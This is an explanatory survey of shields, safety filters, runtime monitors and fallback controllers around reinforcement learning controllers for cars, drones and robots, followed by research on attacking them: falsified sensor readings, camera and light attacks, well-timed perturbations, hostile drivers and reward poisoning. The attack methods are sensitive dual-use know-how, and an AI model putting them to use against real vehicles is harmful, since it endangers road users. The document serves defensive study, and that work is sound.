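# Runtime Verification and Response Gating for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning Controllers

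## Reinforcement learning controllers and the checks placed around them

A reinforcement learning controller is a program that steers a physical system, such as a car, a drone or an aircraft, and that learned to do so by trial and error. During training it tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program to favour actions that bring more reward. The method can handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write good rules by hand, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that it does not guarantee safety during or after training.

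Engineers who need such a guarantee usually leave the controller unchanged and add other programs around it. A runtime monitor reads the running system's data and reports whether a stated property still holds. A gate sits between the controller and the machinery and passes, changes, replaces or rejects each proposed action. Researchers call a gate a "shield" if it is computed from a formal model of the system, usually one with finitely many states, and a "safety filter" if it corrects continuous commands such as steering angles. A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the gate rejects the learned controller's action.

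### Once around the control loop

For example, a car following another on a motorway uses radar to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is changing. These readings, or features computed from them, make up the observation. Radar is noisy, so an estimator combines each new reading with earlier ones and with the car's own speedometer reading to produce a state estimate, the system's best guess of the true gap and speeds. The controller uses this estimate to choose an action, such as accelerating at 0.5 m/s² or braking at 3 m/s². The engine and brakes carry out the command, both cars move, and the radar takes its next reading. This loop could plausibly repeat ten times a second.

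Training adds the reward to this loop. The car might earn points for a steady gap and a smooth ride and lose points for a collision. The designer can write the reward as a formula or train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour. After training, the controller usually chooses actions without receiving a reward.

The standard mathematical description of all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it by five items:

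- a set of states S (for the car, each combination of gap, own speed and speed of the car ahead);
- an initial state;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function, which gives the reward r for each such step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the controller holds its speed, the model might assign probability 0.999 to the other driver also holding speed and 0.001 to the other driver braking hard.

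A policy π is a function from states to actions, and the controller is a learned policy. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, E[G]. On a real road, the policy receives only an observation or estimate of the state s, and many of the problems with faulty or manipulated sensors come from the difference between this input and the true state.

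The safety cost is a sum kept separate from the reward, C = Σ cₜ, where cₜ is 1 if step t violates the safety rule and 0 otherwise. This separation lets a designer seek the highest return among policies whose expected cost E[C] stays below some limit d. A survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, traces a line of research to this idea, known as constrained Markov decision processes, and notes that it gives no safety guarantee during learning. The limit also applies only to the average, so a car that crashes once in a hundred trips, with one violation per crash, satisfies E[C] ≤ 0.01.

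### Why good training is not enough

A reinforcement learning controller has to explore, because it learns what an action does by taking it. If it starts without a model of the road, it can only learn that braking late causes a collision by braking late. A simulated collision does no harm, but the risk of a real one is a reason to have a gate in place before training begins on a physical car.

Even after exploration ends, a controller may still meet corner cases that were missing from its training data. According to Könighofer and colleagues' 2022 survey, some unfamiliar inputs can be detected because the network's predictions vary widely, but others produce confident predictions and pass unnoticed. The failure rates that matter in safety engineering are also far too low to measure from experience. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports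 that commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. One simulator running at real-time speed would need about 114,000 years to cover a billion hours.

A heavy penalty in the reward does not rule out violations, because the controller can trade it off against other rewards. Suppose that tailgating earns 0.5 more reward per trip but raises the chance of a crash by one in a thousand, and that the penalty for a crash is 100. The expected penalty is only 0.1, so a controller that maximises expected return will tailgate. Any penalty above 500 would reverse this, but if tailgating raised the chance of a crash by only one in 100,000, the penalty would have to exceed 50,000. If the danger never came up in training, no penalty has any effect. Discounting weakens the deterrent further. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 for a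 crash ten seconds away weighs about 37 at the moment of decision.

Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 article shows the same trade-off in a small simulation. A drone had to deliver a package across a grid of buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it one cell off course. The reward included a penalty for violating safety. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building. Shields that capped the risk over the next 20 steps at 3% or 5% moved the path slightly away from the walls, and these drones learned faster and received more reward than the unshielded one. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone all the way around, and its final reward was lower. In a second simulation, where the hazard was another drone, the unshielded learner stopped colliding only after many collisions, while the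 shielded learner never collided. These results show that a learner penalized for safety violations can still accept risk in exchange for performance, but they reveal little about how well shields work on roads, because the simulations were simple and the shield had a correct model.

### Verification, monitoring, enforcement and response

Verification before deployment means proving that a system meets its requirements before it runs. Model checking, the best-known automatic method, explores every behaviour that a formal model of the design permits. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues note in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) that this may be infeasible for complex designs. Verification is harder still for a controller that keeps learning, because nobody can prove in advance what it will do while it is still changing. A neural network that is frozen after training is easier to verify. Hobbs and colleagues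 mention notable efforts to do this, but judge that the complexity of these networks often rules out rigorous guarantees.

Runtime monitoring checks the behaviour now taking place rather than all possible behaviours. *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems* (2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which a tool translates a property into an executable monitor that checks the sequence of events as it unfolds. The monitor only detects and reports violations. Some systems also act on these reports to limit the damage, which is called runtime adaptation.

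Runtime enforcement must prevent violations. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes an enforcer that wraps around the system like a proxy, so that every output passes through it, and counters incorrect behaviour before it occurs. Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident that involved both monitoring and enforcement. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona and the aircraft went into a dive. A recorded voice warned "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, installed on the jets less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

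Enforcement is harder on a physical system than on ordinary software. Bloem and colleagues list older techniques, which include halting the program when it misbehaves, deleting or inserting actions, and delaying actions until they prove safe. None of these works for a car at motorway speed, because the car keeps moving whatever the software does. The enforcer must output an acceptable command at every step, and it must act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Suppose the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary queue 60 m away, while the following car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². Stopping takes 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m. The car still satisfies a rule such as "keep at least 5 m from the vehicle ahead", but it will hit the queue unless it can steer around it. A monitor that waits for the gap to reach 5 m will detect the violation too late to prevent the crash, because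 full braking from there slows the car only from 30 to 29 m/s before impact.

A gate must reject actions that lead to states from which a safety violation is unavoidable, even when those states break no rule themselves. The safe set consists of the states from which at least one available course of action keeps the system safe. Computing this set requires a model of how the system moves, so most guarantees in this field are about a model.

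When the gate rejects an action, it must substitute another, and the safety rule may allow several. Bloem and colleagues give the example of traffic lights at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. If the light controller outputs green for both roads, the shield must change the output, but green for the highway alone, green for the farm road alone and red for both would all satisfy the rule. Similarly, the gate in the car might brake gently, brake hard or hand over to the fallback controller, and each option affects comfort and the traffic behind differently.

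### Where the checks sit and where an attacker can reach

The main action check comes after the controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a function that takes the state x and the desired command u_des and returns the actual command u_act. The function must keep the system safe and, subject to that, keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. Alshiekh and colleagues also allow the check to come before the controller, where it gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from.

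| Place on the loop | Check | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Between sensors and state estimate | Input check: are the readings plausible and consistent? | Feed in false readings |
| Between controller and brakes or engine | Gate: may this action pass? | Alter commands, but only with access to the onboard computer |
| Beside the learned controller | Fallback controller, ready to take over | Mislead it through the state estimate it relies on |
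| The road and other vehicles | No check on the road itself; the gate's model has to allow for hostile behaviour | Drive so as to push the car towards danger |
| The reward, during training | Checks on training data and on the reward model | Teach the controller harmful behaviour |

A gate helps more against some of these attacks than others. The kind that Hobbs and colleagues describe does not depend on the controller's inner workings. If every command it lets through is provably safe, the system is safe with any controller, including one that an attacker has corrupted through its reward. False sensor readings are more dangerous, because the gate uses the state estimate to check commands. If the car's sensors report a gap of 100 m when it is 40 m, even a flawless gate will let through a command that causes a crash. Accidental errors have the same effect, and Könighofer and colleagues note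 that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

### Origins

The mathematics goes back to supervisory control, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham introduced in 1982 for systems, such as factories, that move from event to event. They divided events into controllable ones, which an outside supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. The car's own acceleration is controllable, for example, but the other driver's braking is not. The supervisor must keep the system within its specification while disabling as little as possible. The idea was not warmly received. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall that a reviewer for a leading journal said finite automata, the simple state machines on which the theory rests, had no place in control engineering.

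The fallback controller has more practical origins. In the 1990s many factories kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described the Simplex architecture, which let engineers replace control software on a running plant while a trusted safety controller stood by. In their demonstration, audience members rewrote the software that balanced an inverted pendulum, adding any bugs they liked, without degrading the control. Lui Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". He gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The aircraft's sophisticated normal controller should keep it within the range that a simpler controller, based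 on the older 747's control laws, can stabilise. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) applied the scheme to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

Shields came out of hardware design. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed a way to automatically generate a shield from a short list of critical properties. The shield corrects a circuit's outputs without delay and only when necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning in a paper posted in 2017 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2018. Their shield is active both while the controller learns and after it enters service. The tools have since become much easier to use. With the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a researcher working in the supported grid worlds can generate the formal model, compute the shield and train the controller from one Python script.

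## Attacks on what the controller senses

An attacker can make a controller dangerous by changing what it senses, without breaking into the controller itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on reinforcement learning: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. An attack on the observations does not tamper with the other four, so the controller works exactly as it did in training but responds to a situation that does not exist.

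### Writing a sensor threat model

A defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another with better access, so engineers first write down which attacker they have in mind. This description is the threat model, and for sensors it needs five entries. For the car that follows another on a motorway, it might look like this:

| Entry | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know about the controller? | Recordings of earlier trips, but not the software |
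| Channel | Which readings can the attacker change? | The radar's distance reading |
| Budget | By how much? | Up to 5 m |
| Timing | When, and how often? | At most four time steps per trip |
| Aim | What does the attacker want to happen? | A collision with the car ahead |

Attackers vary widely in how much they know about the controller. An attacker with white-box access has the weights of the controller's neural network and can calculate which small change to the input would alter the action most. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may still be able to watch the controller at work, or buy the same product and experiment on it.

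*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) describes attacks on five of a typical robot's input channels: the scene in front of the camera, the GPS signal, the lidar (a laser rangefinder), the motion sensors and the cable that carries the camera's images. It notes that hardware inserted into the camera cable can alter images without being detected by any software integrity check. Some of these attacks require physical contact with the robot, while others only require the attacker to be nearby. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore distinguishes physical, remote and privileged access, and does not assume that one attacker has all three.

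The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change. If o is the true observation and δ the attacker's change to it, the usual rule is

o_adv = o + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

which means that no single number in the observation may change by more than ε. The units matter, because ε = 5 would allow an error of 5 m in the gap and also 5 m/s in the speed. Small budgets can still do harm. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated cars that share what their sensors detect, and let a dishonest car misreport positions by up to half a metre. That was enough to move a vehicle into or out of the victim's lane. The victim braked for no reason on 9 of 12 clear roads. When a stopped vehicle really did block part of the lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 cases, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. A detector built for the same study noticed the false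 data in all 22 runs.

For timing, let xₜ be 1 if the attacker changes the observation at step t and 0 otherwise. A limit of Γ attacked steps is then Σxₜ ≤ Γ. *RACF* (2026) notes that the length of an attack matters relative to how fast the system reacts. Its tests of cars that brake for stop signs count late braking as a failure, even if the car eventually brakes.

An attacker may aim to immobilize a vehicle rather than crash it. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes earlier work in which harmless-looking objects made a cautious driving system stop and stay stopped. A gate that brakes whenever it is uncertain may prevent an attacker from causing a collision, but it also lets an attacker block a road just by raising its uncertainty.

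### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The SA-MDP adds to the ordinary MDP a perturbation set B(s), which contains every state the attacker can make the controller see when the true state is s. With a budget ε, B(s) contains every ŝ for which ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε. The attacker, or adversary, is a function ν that picks one state from B(s), so the controller acts on ν(s) while the environment continues from s.

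Suppose the car brakes whenever the gap reads 42 m or less, and the attacker can change the reading by up to 5 m. At a true gap of 40 m, the attacker can show 45 m and the car will not brake. This works until the true gap shrinks to 37 m, when the highest possible reading is 42 m. The attacker can also cause needless braking when the true gap is above 42 m but no more than 47 m.

For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the worst possible adversary satisfies

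Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Here π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the controller chooses action a when it sees ŝ. The false state appears only in this term, because the transition P and the reward R depend on the true state. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the worst-case value. An engineer with a small enough model can therefore calculate how badly a given controller could do. Replacing the reward with the safety cost, and the minimum with a maximum, gives the worst expected discounted cost. The theory assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state, so it does not cover an attacker who saves a limited number of attacks for the right moment, unless the state also includes the number of attacks left.

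Finding the best controller is harder than evaluating one. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. In an SA-MDP, a policy that chooses partly at random can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best in every state, because one reading can come from several true states. If a displayed gap of 42 m might mean 38 m or 46 m, any response will suit one better than the other. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an attacker gets zero reward under attack. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still gets some reward, because false observations cannot affect it.

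They also prove a limit on the damage:

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

V is the value without an attacker, and the maximum of D runs over all states s and all ŝ in B(s). D is the total variation distance between the controller's action probabilities for the true and the false state, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The bound is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, but returns can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore uninformative unless D stays below about 0.01.

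A controller is harder to attack through its observations if small changes in them hardly change its actions. State-adversarial regularisation therefore adds a penalty during training for any permitted perturbation that would change the action much. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this made controllers considerably more robust. Adversarial training, the more obvious approach, attacks the controller while it learns so that it can learn to withstand attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that for most tasks this either made training unstable or helped little against strong attacks. In one earlier attempt on the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, adversarial training raised the score under attack from −21 to only −5.

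In a robust MDP, the world itself may differ from the model, for example because the road is icier than expected. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this with the SA-MDP and adds that the SA-MDP also describes natural sensor noise. A worst-case calculation made with attackers in mind therefore also covers a worn or badly calibrated sensor, provided that its errors stay within B(s).

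### Physical attacks on cameras in 2026

Whether a real attacker can produce such false readings depends on the sensor. A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing images from two side-by-side lenses. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, made real obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer on the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. In a real driving setting, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack remained feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h. A car braking at 6 m/s² from that speed stops in about 10 m, half the 20 m error.

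The weakness also affected two classical algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combined stereo images with lidar, and a second commercial camera. The best existing defences did not help, so the researchers developed their own. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that the same errors can also arise naturally, and that a sudden stop endangers the vehicles behind. The result is therefore relevant even to engineers who consider a deliberate attack unlikely.

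A second sensor does not necessarily catch the error. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) degraded one lens's view in a stereo camera and left the other clean, and the combined distance estimate was still wrong. In daylight, two countermeasures left roughly 30 to 45% of the error. At night, one image-enhancement method increased the error, making objects that had appeared 32.4% too close appear 37.8% too close.

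Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, studied high dynamic range (HDR) cameras, which take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one picture. The method assumes that the light stays steady between exposures. Pulsed light from outside broke this assumption on eight camera platforms, making some pictures dark and leaving others overexposed or missing detail. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames became extremely dark. A Wyze security camera switched to its low-visibility response in all 10 attack trials, but never under continuous or randomly flashing light.

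The researchers also tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a stationary car. The area around a traffic cone went severely dark in 23% of frames, and the contrast between a target and its background fell by up to 90.8%. OpenPilot's display stopped showing either the planned path or the warning that the path was blocked. Because the car was not moving, the test does not show whether it would have hit the cone. The attack needs a line of sight to the camera and works best in dim surroundings. As a possible defence, Domeke and colleagues rejected any exposure that disagreed with the others before merging the rest. This caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases without rejecting any clean one, and cut the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. They tested this defence on their own night-time image-processing software because the software in commercial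 cameras is closed.

The attacks in these studies changed what cameras and driving systems perceived, but the false readings were not chosen to exploit a particular learned controller. Most research on learned controllers instead shows which false observations would be harmful and assumes that the attacker can deliver them.

### An attack learned from recordings of safe behaviour

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who has only recordings of a controller behaving safely can attack it. The controller learned under a limit on its safety cost and its owner keeps its software secret, both of which might be expected to make it safer.

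The attacker knows very little about the controller. It has 20 recorded episodes and a practice environment for the same task, but it cannot access the network's weights or test inputs on the network. It infers what the controller is trying to avoid from the recordings and its own practice runs, then plans the attack against a stand-in controller of its own. The attacker is assumed to have much more access to the observations. It reads each one as it arrives and can change every number in it, within the budget, at every time step. In practice, this means the attacker has already broken into the software between the sensors and the controller.

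The researchers tested five simulated tasks at three budgets each, with 50 episodes per test. The table gives the mean safety cost per episode.

| Task | What counts as a violation | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | Exceeding 10 km/h | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
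| DroneRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |

Episodes in the four car and drone tasks last at most 300 steps, so a cost of 256 means the controller violated its rule most of the time. The attack did more damage than random noise of the same size in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. The three exceptions were at the smaller budgets on CarRun and DroneRun. In 7 of the 12, it also did more damage than two attacks that could use the controller's internal estimates of reward and cost.

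On MetaDrive, the attacks raised the cost but barely changed the return, which was 256.5 without an attack and between 246.7 and 255.8 with one. An operator who watched only task performance would have seen almost nothing. The violations were mild, however. A cost of 11.93 means about twelve steps of speeding in an episode of up to 1,001 steps, and the cost did not include collisions or road departures. On DroneRun, larger attack budgets raised the cost and also raised the return from 829.0 to 963.9, which was still below the 1,137 earned without an attack.

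Total cost can also be misleading. On DroneCircle, an attack with a larger budget than those in the table caused 94% of episodes to end early. Total cost fell because violations stop when an episode ends, but the rate of violations per step kept rising. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting cost, return and early endings together.

Keeping a controller's own recordings secret would not have helped much, because the median damage was about the same (1.03 times as much) when the attacker learned from a different safe controller for the same task. Publishing recordings of safe behaviour for a task may therefore help an attacker against other controllers.

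The researchers then tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its controller used a compressed version of the camera image together with the measured speed and turning rate. The attack changed these numbers directly and did not try to fool the camera itself. Fan and colleagues report that at ε = 0.1 the robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments, typically after 93 of 300 steps. It never left the track in 20 segments without an attack or in 5 segments with random noise of the same size. Five segments is a small sample, but the robot also stayed on the track in nine segments with random noise of twice that size. Two other attacks with the same limited knowledge forced it off in 10 of 25 segments. The attack was more successful with white-box access, forcing the robot off in 5 of 5 segments.

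### Which defences helped

The same study tested six controllers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The table shows the mean cost per episode at ε = 0.10.

| Controller | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training, attacks that maximise reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial training, attacks that maximise cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
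| Training with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| State-adversarial regularisation, basic | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| State-adversarial regularisation, max-cost variant | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| State-adversarial regularisation, max-reward variant | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

State-adversarial regularisation reduced the cost on every task, and its max-cost variant nearly eliminated it on two of them. But the regularisation also reduced performance. On DroneRun, the unattacked return fell from 1,137 to 553, and the researchers excluded one controller because it earned almost nothing even without an attack. This fits the theory that a controller that hardly reacts to small changes in its observations resists false readings but also responds less to real changes.

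Adversarial training helped somewhat on CarCircle, but on DroneRun the controllers trained this way did worse than the undefended one. Against random noise, however, it cut the cost on CarCircle from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, so a developer who tests only with random noise could conclude that a controller is robust when it is not. The study tested only one trained controller for each combination of task and defence, so the exact figures may be partly due to chance.

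Fan and colleagues also tried to spoil the recordings by adding noise or mixing in episodes of random behaviour. On DroneRun, the damage then ranged from 0.16 to 25 times its original level. On DroneCircle, the damage usually fell, but the recordings also became much less useful for legitimate training.

Training with a different algorithm was a simpler measure that did well on CarRun. The resulting controllers drove more slowly, and so stayed further from the speed limit. They had no violations at budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard controller. Their return was about 7 to 15% lower. A gate that tolerates false readings can likewise keep a margin for errors in the state estimate.

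### Why a few moments can be enough

The attacks on the car, drone and robot controllers ran at every time step, but an attacker may need only a few steps if the system is close to the edge of its safe set. The car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary queue needs 75 m to stop, so it has 5 m to spare if the queue is 80 m away. It covers 3 m in each time step of a tenth of a second, so false readings that delay braking by two steps use up 6 m. The car will then hit the queue even if all later readings are true, unless it can steer around it. The same two false readings at a distance of 200 m would do no harm.

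*Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025), a study from a different research group, measured this effect in a traffic simulator. Learned controllers had to turn left across traffic at a junction without lights, or merge onto a main road from a ramp. Without attacks, they crashed in at most 2% of episodes. The attacker could change the observation in at most four steps of an episode lasting up to 30. It changed about three on average, which raised collision rates to between 56% and 83%.

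This attacker was itself a reinforcement learning program that learned when to attack. Such programs learn poorly from few attempts, so the researchers first trained an "expert" on records of earlier successful attacks. The new attacker imitated this expert at first and relied on it less as it improved. The guidance helped most where learning from scratch had gone badly, raising the collision rate against one controller in the left-turn task from 39% to 81%. But in the merging task, an attacker without guidance did as well or better against two of the three controllers, so a defender should not count on good timing being hard to learn. The attacker did have white-box access, and the controllers had only 14,000 steps of training, so better-trained controllers might resist the attacks better.

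Timing can matter even when every reading is genuine. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, delayed parts of the observation, so that a current camera image might be paired with an old speed reading. One controller's collision rate in CARLA rose from 6.8% to 35.6% when the attacker chose the moment and the sensor. With random choices it was 4.0%, or 12.0% when both kinds of data were late. Vulnerability to late data did not go together with vulnerability to altered values, as another controller crashed more often when the attacker altered the values (32.2%) than when the data came late (18.6%). The delay attack was not sparse, affecting about 24 steps of episodes lasting at most 50, but it shows that a limit on the size of the change is not always the right budget. If a car is approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s, a distance reading that is one second old is off by 30 m even though the sensor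 worked perfectly. A threat model should therefore also limit how old a reading may be.

Training can also concentrate on the dangerous moments. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a controller against an attacker limited to 5 steps per episode, with plenty of normal driving included. In a left-turn task, such attacks raised a standard controller's collision rate from 0% to 82–90%, depending on the perturbation budget. The specially trained controller crashed in about 4% of episodes at the two smaller budgets and 39% at the largest. Without attacks it never crashed, but it drove about 15% more slowly (11.0 m/s instead of 13.0), so some of its advantage may come from caution rather than better handling of false readings. All three studies of timing used simulators and share an author, Xiaolin Chang of Beijing Jiaotong University, so independent tests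 on real vehicles would be valuable.

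## Manipulated environments, rewards and reward models

An attacker can also make a controller dangerous without tampering with its sensors. Another driver can deliberately provoke a mistake even though every sensor reading is accurate. Someone with access to the training process can change what the controller learns.

| Manipulation | What the attacker must control | What changes in the learned policy | When the damage shows |
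|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile road user | A nearby vehicle | Nothing | During the encounter |
| Altered transitions | The simulator or other training environment | It expects the wrong consequences from its actions | As soon as it drives on a real road |
| Altered rewards | The reward signal or a stored data set | It prefers the attacker's actions | In ordinary driving |
| Corrupted labels | Some of the human judgements behind a reward model | It prefers whatever the reward model overrates | In ordinary driving, where the reward model is wrong |
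| Planted trigger | Part of the training process, or the finished model | It gains a hidden response to one signal | Only when the signal appears |

### Hostile road users

A hostile driver can attack a driving controller without access to its software. Other drivers' behaviour is part of the MDP's transition function P, so a controller trained only among polite drivers has learned the wrong P for a road with a hostile one.

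In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained a controller in a simple motorway simulator among cars that followed fixed rules, then trained the surrounding cars to attack it. An attacking car received a reward of 1 if only the victim crashed, 0.5 if both crashed and −1 if only the attacker did. The victim received less reward among these cars than among the rule-following ones. A new controller trained among the attackers received more reward than the original and drove for longer, averaged over 100 runs. The study does not report crash rates, and the new controller was tested against the kind of attacker it had trained against, so a different hostile driver might still defeat it.

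A gate has a similar weakness because its model must make assumptions about other drivers, and a hostile driver can exploit any that are too optimistic. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the rear car reacts after 0.1 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². A gap of 3 m is just enough if the front car never brakes harder than that. But if the front car can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 56 m while the rear car needs 78 m, so the gap must be at least 22 m.

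### The smallest change that reverses a preference

Poisoning the rewards changes the controller itself. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, wrote one of the founding papers on this attack. Their attacker edits the rewards in a recorded data set before the learner uses it, and leaves the states and actions alone. The attacker picks a target policy π† and looks for the smallest change that makes it the best one:

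minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ over all reward functions R̂

subject to Q̂(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, a) + m, for every state s and every action a ≠ π†(s)

R is the true reward and R̂ the poisoned one. Q̂(s, a) is the expected return under R̂ from taking action a in state s and then following π†. The margin m is greater than 0, so that no other policy ties with the target.

For example, suppose that keeping a safe distance earns a reward of 0.8, driving close earns 0.6, and the choice does not affect later rewards. The controller learns to keep its distance. If an attacker adds 0.3 to the reward for driving close, that action earns 0.9 and becomes the better choice by a margin of 0.1. The attacker could get the same margin by raising the reward for driving close by 0.15 and lowering the reward for keeping a safe distance by 0.15, which halves the largest single change.

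Ma and colleagues prove that the largest single change in the smallest possible attack lies between ½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ. Δ is the target action's largest shortfall from the best alternative in any state, plus the margin. In the example, Δ is 0.3 and future rewards do not count (γ = 0), so both limits equal 0.15. With γ = 0.9 and the same Δ, the limits are 0.015 and 0.285. The attack may then need only tiny changes, because their effects add up over many steps.

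Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, extended the attack to a controller that is still learning from live experience. Their attacker knows the true MDP but not the learning algorithm. It lowers the rewards for every action except the target, so it alters a reward only when the learner tries something else. If the learner makes 100,000 decisions and tries keeping its distance only 500 times before giving up on it, lowering that reward by 0.3 each time changes the rewards by 150 in total, whereas adding 0.3 each time it drives close would change them by 29,850. Because the learner has stopped keeping its distance by the end of training, an auditor who inspects only the last part of the log may find almost no altered rewards.

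### Tasks that resist reward poisoning

Rakhsha and colleagues also prove that changing the rewards can teach a learner any target policy, but their proof puts no limit on the size of the rewards. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a small example in which the attacker fails because the rewards are limited. The example has two states, and each run lasts two steps. In state 1, staying earns 0.25 and moving to state 2 earns 1. In state 2, staying earns 0.6 and moving back earns 1. The attacker wants the learner to always stay, but can change only the rewards for moving, and only to values between 0 and 1.

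Staying in state 1 for both steps earns 0.5. Even if the attacker removes the entire reward for moving, a learner that moves to state 2 and then stays there earns 0.6, so the attack falls short by 0.1.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, generalised such cases into a test for linear MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The test computes the largest margin m* that an attacker can give the target policy without changing the rewards for the target's own actions. If m* is above 0, the attacker can make the learner follow the target in nearly all episodes, with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise the task resists attacks that use so little tampering, even if the learner has no special defence. For the two-state example, m* is −0.1.

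The researchers also applied the test to three simulated control tasks, using learned linear approximations of each. Where the test predicted that an attack would work, the learner adopted the attacker's goal in 97 to 100% of cases. Where it predicted failure, the attack failed to achieve that goal in 88 to 93% of cases, so about one "robust" rating in ten was wrong. The same task could receive either rating, depending on the approximation. A "robust" rating is therefore evidence about one target policy and one approximation, and it does not certify the real system.

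A range check on incoming rewards gives some protection because it enforces the kind of limit that stopped the attack in the two-state example. But *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that an attacker who can change each reward by only a limited amount can still teach a standard learning algorithm the target policy if the limit is high enough.

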